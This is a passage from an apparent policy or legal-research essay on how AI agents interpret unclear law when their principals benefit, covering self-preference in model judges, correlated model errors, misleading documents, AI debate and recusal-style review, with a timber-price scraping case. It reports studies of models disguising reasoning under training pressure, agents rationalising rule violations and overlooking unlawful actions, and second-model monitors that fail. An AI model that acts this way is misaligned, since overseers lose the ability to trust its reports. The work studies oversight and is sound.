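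O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning could help show what it knew or intended. It might expose an agent that recognises an order as illegal but carries it out anyway. It is less useful for telling a good-faith reading from a rationalisation, because the two may look the same in writing. Models can also learn to disguise their reasoning when training penalises what they write. Comparing an agent's readings when different parties benefit seems a better method, since it does not depend on the agent's explanation of its own reasoning.

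### Which human premises carry over

The argument for separation has two premises. The first is that law is often open to more than one reasonable reading, which is true whoever reads it. The second is that a stake in the outcome affects how an interpreter reads the law, and there is some evidence of this for AI agents. Howe and Carroll's experiment shows that rewards in training can distort how a small model applies written principles. The evidence on tasks and users also suggests such an effect, but it does not separate bias from carelessness, weak legal reasoning and obedience.

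It is less clear whether the third premise, that the interpreter cannot see the shift, applies to AI agents. Pronin traced the bias blind spot to introspection, and we have no reason to assume that a model's failures have the same cause. Models also seem to respond better to reminders than people do. When Hui and colleagues told agents to respect intellectual property, violations fell to between 10% and 25%. In Okamoto's study, a neutral request to double-check led many agents to switch to a certified vendor, whereas warnings had little effect on the disputants in Babcock's experiments. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents had often just neglected a clear rule, while the disputants were judging a doubtful case. Howe and Carroll's model also explained away its principles even though they were in the prompt.

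A company can also hide from an agent who benefits from an interpretation, which it can rarely do with an employee. It can give a legal question to a fresh copy of its agent without revealing which answer the company prefers. The copy would still have any bias from training. It might also be a poor judge of the original's work because of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from other sources.

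The fourth premise, that penalties for bad faith don't reach sincere interpreters, also applies to agents because they have no money to lose and no fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues count the loss of that fear among the dangers of replacing officials with AI henchmen. A penalty can still reach the company, which can test an agent on thousands of disputes before using it and then retrain or replace it, as no court could do with a judge. But the company has to want to correct the agent, and an insurer has little reason to look for a bias that saves it the cost of sending notices.

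## Whether another AI model can be the independent reader or the opponent

A company that doubts its agent's reading of a statute could have another AI model check it. The second model can do this in seconds for very little money, whereas an insurer, for example, could never afford a lawyer's second opinion on every doubtful rule. The check is useful only if the second model tends to disagree when the first is wrong.

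### What "another model" can mean

The second model may be a fresh copy of the first, a different model from the same developer, or a model from another developer. A fresh copy starts without the instructions, files and half-finished work that the original has accumulated, but it keeps any bias from training.

Another model from the same developer may have been trained differently, although the data and rewards are often similar, and the developer's commercial interests are the same. A model from another developer is free of those interests, but it may still be biased the same way on some questions because other developers also reward models for finishing tasks.

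| Second model | Stake | Errors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh copy | Same training and developer, but the company can hide the task and the user | Nearly all shared | The company using it |
| Another model from the same developer | Same developer, probably similar rewards | Many shared | The company using it |
| Model from another developer | Different developer, possibly similar rewards | Fewer shared, but still many | The company using it, unless an outsider runs the check |

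The last column hardly changes because an insurer can rent any of these models, write its instructions and decide which answers to keep. Buying the second model from a different developer does not prevent opinion shopping, because the insurer can do it with a single model. If a model gives the convenient reading in 20% of independent runs, an insurer that asks ten times will get that reading at least once with a probability of about 0.89.

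### Models that rate their own work

The simplest check is to ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether its last action was lawful. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of check works badly, because models rated an action as safer or more correct when it was part of their own earlier work than when they saw the same action in a fresh context. All ten models tested did this in at least some settings.

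In one coding test, a model's ratings in a fresh context ranked working code above faulty code about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated code in the same response in which it wrote it. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when it was their own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Letting one of the models reason more did not reliably help.

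Moving the action into a fresh context is a simple remedy that mostly removes the effect. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The tasks were short and none concerned law, so the effect could be larger or smaller for an agent that has worked for days on the assumption that it need not send notices.

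Labels had more influence in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, an experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026). Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score, but some models had made better selections, and most of the other judges also rated those higher. After the researchers adjusted for this and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the models showed no remaining preference for their own selections.

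Next they labelled selections as the judge's own or as the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of their actual source. All ten models shifted in this direction, and six both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Overall ratings of research proposals showed a smaller effect in the same direction, although the "own" label slightly lowered feasibility scores.

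These two studies disagree about how much a stated author matters, perhaps because they used different tasks. A model can check code against what it does, but it has little evidence to use when it rates the originality of a story outline, so the stated author may influence its rating more. Interpreting an unclear statute probably falls somewhere in between. A company loses nothing by leaving the author's name off a legal memo before a second model reads it.

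### Written criteria do not remove the bias

Legal review has written standards, which might leave less room for favouritism than a general question about quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this with twelve models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Each judge had to say whether an answer met a specific criterion, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. A program could check the same criterion, so the researchers could measure how often a judge passed an answer that had failed. They divided that rate for the judge's own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

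On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, though most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is, because the model judged 97% of the software tests correctly overall and so probably passed other models' failures very rarely, which makes the denominator small. Qwen 3 235B showed no self-preference on the same problems, so the bias is not inevitable.

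The bias also extended to models from the same family, meaning versions of one model line such as Google's Gemma. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judge models with human raters in seven languages and found a similar bias. In nine of the twelve pairings where the judge and the writing model were related, the judge favoured that model. Replacing an agent with a smaller or newer model from the same developer may therefore leave some of the favouritism in place.

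PRIMEAPE also shows why a good explanation from the second model is weak evidence that its answer is right. The model judges often gave reasons that fitted their verdicts even when those verdicts differed from the human raters'. Such an explanation shows a compliance officer only that the model can defend its answer, and on Kunda's account, people who have reasoned their way to the answer they wanted can do that too.

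Pombal and colleagues then had the largest models from five families vote. This reduced self-preference and usually improved accuracy, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families they came from. Self-preference also fell when the criteria on which judges disagreed were dropped. If this also holds for legal questions, disagreement between models could identify the ones that need a human lawyer, even if a majority vote could not be trusted to answer them.

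### How much self-preference is real

A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. It might then choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it cannot tell them apart, and earlier researchers would have counted that choice as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating four earlier studies with an added comparison.

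They took the questions on which a judge model had given a worse answer than a rival. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer, and then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model. If the judge was merely confused, it should vote for both about equally often. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

Self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

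On mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning, but only 20 percentage points remained after the comparison. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure fell from 21% to −4 points, meaning it slightly preferred the other models' mistakes. Across all the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. After the comparison, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

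This is a serious correction to the earlier literature, and it agrees with Chae's unlabelled experiment, in which self-preference disappeared. The remaining bias of about a tenth is an average across models, and those with negative results pull it towards zero. Qwen 2.5 72B kept more than a third of its original bias. Larger models tended to keep more, which matters because companies would rather use a strong model to check legal work. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

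Pombal's newer results seem to point the other way. To allow for difficulty, they sorted the programming answers by how often all twelve judges had misjudged them, and looked for self-preference within each group. It persisted in three of the four judges they examined, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. But this comparison is looser than Roytburg's, because grouping by average difficulty cannot separate favouritism from a judge's own misunderstandings. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem that other judges find easy, it will write faulty code and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding.

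Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a first premium can never be an "increase", and a copy of the agent approves the conclusion. The copy may have favoured its own work, or it may have been unable to see the mistake. The reason matters for the remedy, because hiding the author can help only with favouritism. It might not matter to someone who relies on the second opinion, since the customer gets no notice in either case.

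### Hiding the author

A judge model may recognise its own writing without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this in a reading test with long passages and multiple-choice questions. Each judge compared its own answer and reasons with a rival's. The researchers were most interested in cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

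Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer or to prefer it. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the two versions. The same changes had much less effect when a model judged two answers by others, so they seem to have worked by disguising the author. But the improvement was modest. One model, Mistral Small 24B, chose the correct rival answer 27% of the time before the change and 34% afterwards.

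Mahbub and Feng then tried a stronger disguise by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers would look like its own work. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style left, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with.

An editor can remove an agent's name and favourite phrases from a memo about Safeco's premiums, but must leave in its answer on whether a notice is required. A copy of the agent that would have reached the same conclusion is likely to find the memo convincing. If the copy answered the question without seeing the memo, the memo couldn't sway it, but their shared training could easily lead it to the same answer.

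### Models that make the same mistakes

A model from another developer should be a better check if it goes wrong on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. It was also higher for models that were individually more accurate, which suggests that as models improve, their mistakes become more alike. A company that chooses the two strongest models may therefore get less protection than it would expect from their separate test scores.

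*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made little difference. The article cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Suppose each reader approves 30% of unsound readings. With a correlation of 0.77, the formula for two readers who both approve an unsound reading gives about 25%, so the second reader catches only about one in six of the first reader's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.2, the midpoint of the human range, both approve about 13%, and the second reader catches more than half. These results are only illustrative, because forecasting errors are distances between a probability and an outcome, not yes-or-no decisions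 about law, and the human figures come from other research on other questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since such questions have only a few wrong options, but 87% is still high. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 readers were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

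PRIMEAPE also found that a majority vote did not beat the best single judge. This alone does not prove that the models' errors are correlated, since a vote can lose to the best model partly because it includes weaker ones. Together with the 87% figure, though, it is good reason not to treat agreement among fifteen models as fifteen independent opinions.

At least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, though with 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, some correct answers will be lucky. Nobody knows in advance which dissenting answer is right, so having a lawyer review any question on which a capable model dissents would be more sensible than relying on the lone dissenter. That review would still miss questions on which every model makes the same mistake, which is especially likely where the training data contain a common but wrong account of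 a rule.

Companies would do better to measure shared errors than to infer them from the developer's name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts for wrong answers that models in general tend to give. Each model answers every question five times. The researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer, and compare this with the rate they would expect from the pair's error rates and the wrong answers that other models choose. Agreement above that rate suggests that the pair has something particular in common. An insurer could choose a second model by running the same test on decided insurance disputes, although many old decisions will be in the models' training data.

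### A reader misled by the file

A model that has no stake and makes few mistakes of its own still depends on the documents it receives. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered without documents, then with the genuine legal texts, and then with altered versions. The alterations changed details such as dates, exceptions or the relation between two provisions, or added irrelevant material that hinted at the wrong answer, but never stated that answer outright.

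| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With misleading documents, the two stronger models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though they had answered most of the questions correctly from memory and the instructions allowed them to disregard documents that seemed misleading. GPT-oss-20B scored 88% with genuine documents, but about 36% when a fifth of the material was altered.

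Molfetta and colleagues compare these results with results on medical questions and argue that models are especially vulnerable in law. The comparison only partly supports that claim. With misleading documents, GPT-oss-120B did much better on medical questions than on legal ones, scoring 55%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 90% to 19% on the medical questions. Most of the models had the same weakness in both subjects.

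The legal test is also harsh in marking a model wrong when someone has changed the date in a statute and the model correctly applies the changed date. The experiment therefore measures trust in sources more than skill in interpretation, though a second reader also needs to know when to distrust a source. Although none of the models gained anything from the wrong answer, whoever controlled the file could still largely control the result.

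An interested company would rarely forge a statute and is more likely to supply only the helpful cases or to describe its own conduct too kindly, as the CIA did when it sought advice on interrogation. Letting the second model fetch the law from an official source would deal with missing or altered statutes, but the model would still depend on the company for facts that only the company knows, such as how its pricing system treats a customer with a poor credit score.

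### Debate before a weaker judge

A model can also serve as an opponent. In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers to the same question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The debaters take turns making claims and attacking each other's, and then the judge picks a winner. Developers can also reward the winner in training.

In a debate about Safeco, one model might first claim that an "increase" needs an earlier, lower price. The other could reply that the statute also protects first-time buyers, and that the price without the credit score is a fair comparison. If the first model disputes only the choice of comparison, the judge can concentrate on that point instead of the whole question. The hope is that a judge will recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if the judge could not have found it unaided.

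Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the debate method in 2018. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems thought to be far too hard for that judge alone. The proof is a reason to try debate on legal questions, but it is no guarantee that debate will work on them, because real models do not play perfectly and interpreting a statute is not a mathematical problem with a definite solution.

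In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. *The Oversight Game* summarises that year's work on weak judges as finding that such supervision can succeed, but fails when the gap in ability becomes too large.

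Newer work has not settled the matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, chosen so that the judges would not already know the answers. Human judges became more accurate, especially the less confident ones. Weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and their results ranged from significant improvement to worse accuracy.

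*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion in a narrower setting, where a weaker judge must decide whether a stronger model's proposed answer to a problem deserves a reward in training. The study compares judging the answer alone with judging it after hearing from a critic or from a single adviser. Judging a proposed answer is closer to legal review than an open question is, because a company usually has a reading it would like to use and needs to know what is wrong with it. The article also describes 2025 research comparing four kinds of supervision game. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

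The experiments on stories and discoveries did not ask what a law means, so debate may work better or worse on legal questions. Statutes and judgments are mostly public, and Kenton's results suggest that debate may add less when the judge could have read the text anyway. The right answer is also harder to establish. Researchers could use disputes that a court decided after the models' training ended, and see whether debate brings the judge closer to the court's decision. Companies will have to follow that decision even if it is not the best reading of the statute.

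A fresh copy of the agent would make a better opponent than second reader. A second reader who shares the agent's beliefs will probably agree with it, but an opponent is told to attack the reading whatever its own view. Two copies assigned to opposite sides may therefore find arguments that neither would have produced if asked for a neutral opinion. Both could still miss an argument that their training left out, like the Property Clause in the 2026 records opinion, so using another developer's model as the opponent has some value.

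The judge matters more than the opponent. If the judge is another copy, it may find the agent's side more convincing for the reasons that Mahbub and Feng identified, and the company can repeat the debate until it likes the verdict. On present evidence, a human judge is safer for important questions, preferably one whom the company did not choose and who can look up the law without relying on either debater.

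## Applying the four devices to an agent's legal decisions

A company whose agents act hundreds of times a day cannot refer every doubtful point of law to a human judge, even if that would be safest. It has to decide which questions the agent should not answer itself, who should answer them instead, and what the agent does while it waits. All four devices can help, but each is weaker in some way when the interpreter is an AI agent.

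### A supplier's website

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to buy timber. Each morning the agent could log in to a supplier's website with the furniture maker's account and copy the prices of 3,000 products, which would help it bargain. The site's terms of use forbid automated tools, and last month the supplier emailed the furniture maker to object to such tools.

The relevant American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking statute that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2021). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information do not break this law by obtaining it for an improper purpose. Lawfare describes the Court's test as whether a gate is up or down. The furniture maker has a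 valid password, so the gate may be up. But the Court left open whether a written policy can close a gate. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that kept entering Facebook with its users' passwords after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

In a newer case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an optional AI agent that shops for its user. In March 2026, a trial judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, according to Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*. The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on August 4, partly for a technical reason explained in National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Comet ran on the user's own computer, which sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back. Perplexity's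 servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The furniture maker's agent could accurately cite this as the case in which a court let an AI agent onto a website against the owner's wishes, but that would be misleading because the furniture maker is in the position of Comet's users, not of Perplexity. The court did not decide whether those users were authorised, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate them through its terms of service. But the court also worried about exposing ordinary users of AI agents to criminal liability, which helps the furniture maker. A reader with a stake in the answer could find credible support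 for either side.

### Who notices the doubt

An agent that decides for itself when to step aside is in the same position as Justice Benjamin, who ruled on his own recusal. It may also not notice that there is anything to decide. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a language model can pick one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the debate through which people usually settle them. The furniture maker's agent might take "authorised" to mean "has a password" and log in, leaving no sign that another reading existed.

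*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment which suggests that models often interpret the same rule differently. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from a constitution published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Someone who consulted only one model would not have seen this disagreement. Many of the rules were vaguer than most statutes, though, and one of the most disputed required the model to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

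The company should therefore choose the triggers in advance and have separate software apply them to the agent's planned actions. For websites, the software could check whether the agent is about to log in to someone else's system, whether the terms mention automated tools, and whether the owner has objected. These checks require little judgment, like checking a list of a judge's shareholdings. To catch doubts that nobody foresaw, the software could put the planned action to models from two developers and treat any disagreement between them as a trigger.

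The company still has a reason to keep the list of triggers short, and even a perfect reader cannot stop an unlawful action that never reaches her. An outside auditor could therefore examine a sample of the actions that set off no trigger.

### What developers tell their models

Published instructions from AI developers leave much of the legal interpretation to the model. *Law-Following AI* notes that leading companies already tell their agents to follow the law, but this instruction does not help much when the law is unclear. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, told them to comply with applicable laws. But OpenAI conceded in it that it was often ambiguous which laws applied and that the company could offer no simple procedure for compliance. A February 2025 version says more briefly that a model must not take illegal actions itself.

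Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 warns Claude against motivated reasoning toward conclusions that would let it finish a task that has run into obstacles. It also calls for particular care before Claude concludes that a safeguard or boundary does not apply, and recommends considering a pause for human confirmation before a destructive action.

The furniture maker's agent should follow this advice, but it is only a warning. Reminders have helped agents follow rules that are mostly clear, but nobody has shown that they work when the law is doubtful. Neither company's document assigns doubtful questions to a legal reader who is independent of both the model and the people it works for.

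The developers also have a stake in these instructions, since customers may prefer an agent that refuses less. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that companies usually write the policies they train their models on, and that the public often has little chance to scrutinise the choices behind them.

### Passing the question on

For an agent, recusal means declining to settle the question and passing it to someone else. The nearest published proposal is "algorithmic resignation", from Bhatt and Sargeant's *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (2024). An organisation decides beforehand when people should work without an AI system's help, and builds that limit into the system. A law firm might let its staff use ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients. A milder version, which Bhatt and Sargeant call nudging, leaves the system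 available but warns the user that its answer is uncertain.

Bhatt and Sargeant mainly want to stop people from relying too heavily on AI, and they do not discuss an agent with a stake in a legal question. Their proposal is still useful here because the organisation, rather than the system, decides when the system should withdraw.

Unlike judicial recusal, this does not pass the decision to a disinterested replacement. A recused judge's case goes to a colleague, but an agent's question will naturally go to its user. In the timber case, the user is the purchasing manager, whose bonus may depend on the timber bill, so the decision would move from an interested interpreter to the beneficiary. Bhatt and Sargeant recognise that managers' incentives can differ from their organisation's. The furniture maker should name a recipient outside the purchasing department before any question arises, although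 that person will still work for the company.

The agent seldom needs the rule of necessity, because it can usually wait if it finds no disinterested interpreter. It can also ask the supplier. Only the supplier can grant permission to use its site, so a short email might settle the question more reliably than any reading of the statute. An agent working towards a savings target may overlook this option because the supplier might refuse.

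### A neutral question for an independent reader

Whoever receives the question needs a fair version of it. "May we check our own prices with our own login?" invites a yes, and "May our bot copy a site whose owner has told us to stop?" invites a no. A more neutral version would be:

> A business has a valid account on another business's website. The site's terms forbid automated tools, and the owner has objected to them in writing. Software on the account holder's computer logs in and copies prices. Is this access "without authorization"?

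This version leaves out the names, the industry and which of the two businesses is asking. It keeps the location of the software because that fact mattered in the Amazon case. National Law Review lists other facts that could change the result, such as whether the agent evaded a technical barrier or acted without a specific instruction from its user. The agent might omit an unfavorable fact, so the company should take these details from its computer logs instead of the agent's summary.

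The reader may still guess who is asking, since website owners seldom send such questions. To test for this, the company can send a second version written as if the supplier were asking. If the two answers differ, a person should decide.

An independent counsel for an agent is a person or model that interprets the law for the agent. The principal cannot instruct it or dismiss it over an unwelcome answer. A liability insurer or a trade association could run such a service and record every question, which would stop a customer from asking ten times and keeping the answer it likes best.

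The reader should not owe its loyalty to the company either. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. Such duties would suit a personal assistant but would be a poor fit for a model that tells the furniture maker what the law means.

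This arrangement gives up some advantages of a human lawyer. She can call the company and ask why it wants the prices. She can also resign, which may embarrass the company. If a model refuses, the company can ignore the refusal without consequence unless someone else learns of it.

### Agreement before an act that cannot be undone

A company can require a second reader's agreement before its agent does anything it cannot undo, but it is easy to misjudge which acts those are. Deleting copied prices does not undo the access used to obtain them. The trial judge in the Amazon case ordered Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had obtained, but that could not undo their access either. If the law forbids the login itself, the furniture maker breaks the law as soon as its agent logs in, so the second reader has to agree before then.

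Suppose the company's agents plan 200 doubtful actions a day, of which 50 would be unlawful. An agent that wrongly clears 40% of the unlawful ones lets 20 through. If a second model with the same error rate must also clear each action, and its errors are independent of the agent's, only 8 get through (50 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the chance that both clear an unlawful action is 28%, and 14 get through. If it is 0.77, the average correlation between forecasts by models from three developers, 17 get through, so adding the second model stops only three more unlawful actions a day.

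### Twenty questions for a lawyer

Sending all 200 actions to a lawyer at $300 each would cost $60,000 a day. *Law-Following AI* rejects consultation on every legal question because it would dramatically reduce the agents' efficiency. Sending only 20 would cost $6,000 a day, saving the company $13.5 million over 250 working days.

The protection that the $6,000 buys depends on which 20 actions the lawyer checks. If each model clears 90% of the 150 lawful actions, again with a correlation of 0.5, then about 142 actions pass both models, including the 14 unlawful ones. A lawyer who checks 20 of those 142 at random will find about two of the 14 unlawful actions.

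| Arrangement | Unlawful actions per day that go ahead | Lawyer's fees per day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 | $0 |
| Two models, independent errors | 8 | $0 |
| Two models, correlation 0.5 | 14 | $0 |
| The same two models, and a lawyer checks 20 cleared actions at random | About 12 | $6,000 |
| A lawyer who makes no mistakes checks all 200 | 0 | $60,000 |

If the company sent her only the actions on which the models disagree, she would see none of the 14 that both models wrongly cleared. If an action already needs both models' approval, the company has blocked the ones they disagree on, so she could only release those that are lawful.

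A better approach is to group the actions by legal question. Many of the 200 will raise the same question on the same facts, as when several suppliers use the same standard terms. If each question covers ten actions on average, 20 answers are enough. But a single wrong answer will then allow ten unlawful actions a day until someone notices, so each question deserves more care than a single action would.

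### An assigned opponent

Because there are only 20 questions, the company can have a model argue against each proposed answer. In the timber case, the opposing model would take the supplier's side. It would argue that the email withdrew the company's permission, as the letter did in *Power Ventures*, and that the Amazon ruling protected a software maker rather than its customers. The proposer would rely on the valid password, *Van Buren* and the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Someone outside purchasing would then decide.

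The real supplier takes no part in this debate. A model can argue from published law, but it has no information about why the supplier bans automated tools or whether the supplier has already tried to block this account. The supplier also cannot appeal a decision it never hears about. The company could partly make up for this by having its agent identify itself to every website it visits, so that the owner can object or block it. According to National Law Review, Comet did not send the signal that would have let Amazon do this.

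On these facts, the agent should probably wait. The email makes the legal risk serious, and waiting would do little harm because a clerk can look up today's prices by hand while the company asks for permission. If there were no email and only a standard ban in the terms of use, the case for going ahead would be stronger.

### Predicting what a court would hold

The company could ask its own agent to predict how a court would rule, instead of finding a different reader. O'Keefe and colleagues describe predicting judgments as a crucial task for law-following agents, which could base their view of an action's legality on what a court would probably decide. Researchers can compare forecasts with later rulings, so a consistent lean towards the client would eventually show. But asking for a forecast does not remove the lean, since Spamann asked his students for forecasts and these still leaned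 towards the client.

The Amazon litigation shows how difficult such forecasts can be, since a sensible forecast in April 2026 could have been wrong by August. In April, an agent would have found a new ruling against Perplexity that rested on Ninth Circuit precedent. By September, the Ninth Circuit had thrown out that order and, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), had left its own ruling in place. On December 1, a judge trimmed Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

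Legal skill may not be the main obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. But a high grade does not show that a model would give the same answer if it represented the other side. Past decisions are also imperfect evidence, because judges often omit parts of their reasoning from published opinions.

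The agent has to know which court's decisions to predict. If the supplier's servers are in Ireland and the furniture maker is in Oregon, an agent with a stake in the outcome could choose whichever law is more convenient. Kolt and colleagues list several possible rules, such as using the law of the place where the system operates or where its user is, and ask who should have the authority to choose. The company should at least choose its rule before it knows which answer it prefers.

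Someone must also decide how likely a favourable ruling has to be before the agent acts, and it should not be the purchasing manager. *Law-Following AI* would let agents take some legal risk. Suppose an agent with perfectly calibrated forecasts acts whenever an action is at least 70% likely to be lawful. Of every 100 actions it takes at exactly 70%, about 30 will be unlawful. That rate might be tolerable for copying prices but not for copying medical records.

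The forecast should assume that the case reaches a court. Similarly, American tax law forbids some taxpayers from factoring in the chance that nobody will audit them. An agent that also factors in the chance that the supplier never notices is behaving like an AI henchman.

### Redrafting the rule

A company could instead leave its agent less to interpret. He and colleagues tested this on the five rules from their set of 56 that produced the most disagreement when one model read them in twelve ways. They told the model to read each rule broadly, narrowly or by one of ten other methods taken from the interpretation of statutes. They measured disagreement with a formula from information theory:

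Disagreement = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of the twelve readings that reach verdict *y*. The result is 0 if all twelve agree, 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split evenly. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and He and colleagues kept those that reduced disagreement. They then tested the new wordings on 5,000 other conversations.

| Original rule | Redraft | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
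|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small edits removed most of the disagreement, although even the original averages were below the level that one dissenter in twelve would produce. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for the redrafts in the table. A lawyer might object that a reply that says nothing about slavery may break a duty to oppose it but does not break a ban on promoting it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from new wordings that require less of the model.

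The furniture maker cannot rewrite a federal statute, but it can give its agent a stricter rule. For example, it might forbid the agent to log in without written permission to any site whose terms ban automated tools or whose owner has objected. Such a rule leaves little room for argument, but it also forbids some lawful visits.

"Log in wherever the company has a valid password" is just as clear, but it gives the company what it wants. He and colleagues accept that consistent readings may still depart from what the rule's author intended. Here the company writes the internal rule, so redrafting would only move the self-interested interpretation from the agent to whoever writes the rule. An independent reader should therefore compare the internal rule with the statute. This is needed only once per rule, so it takes much less work than reviewing each action. Howe and Carroll's experiment showed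 that even a clear rule does not guarantee obedience.

### Delay and excessive refusal

These checks take time. Two models can answer within seconds, but a lawyer may need a day, and timber prices may change by then. The company can avoid much of the delay by getting answers to common questions before its agents need them. In an emergency, it could follow the British rule for urgent warrants and let the agent act first, with a review within three days. It should limit this exception to cases where waiting would harm someone, because a purchasing department could treat almost any purchase as urgent.

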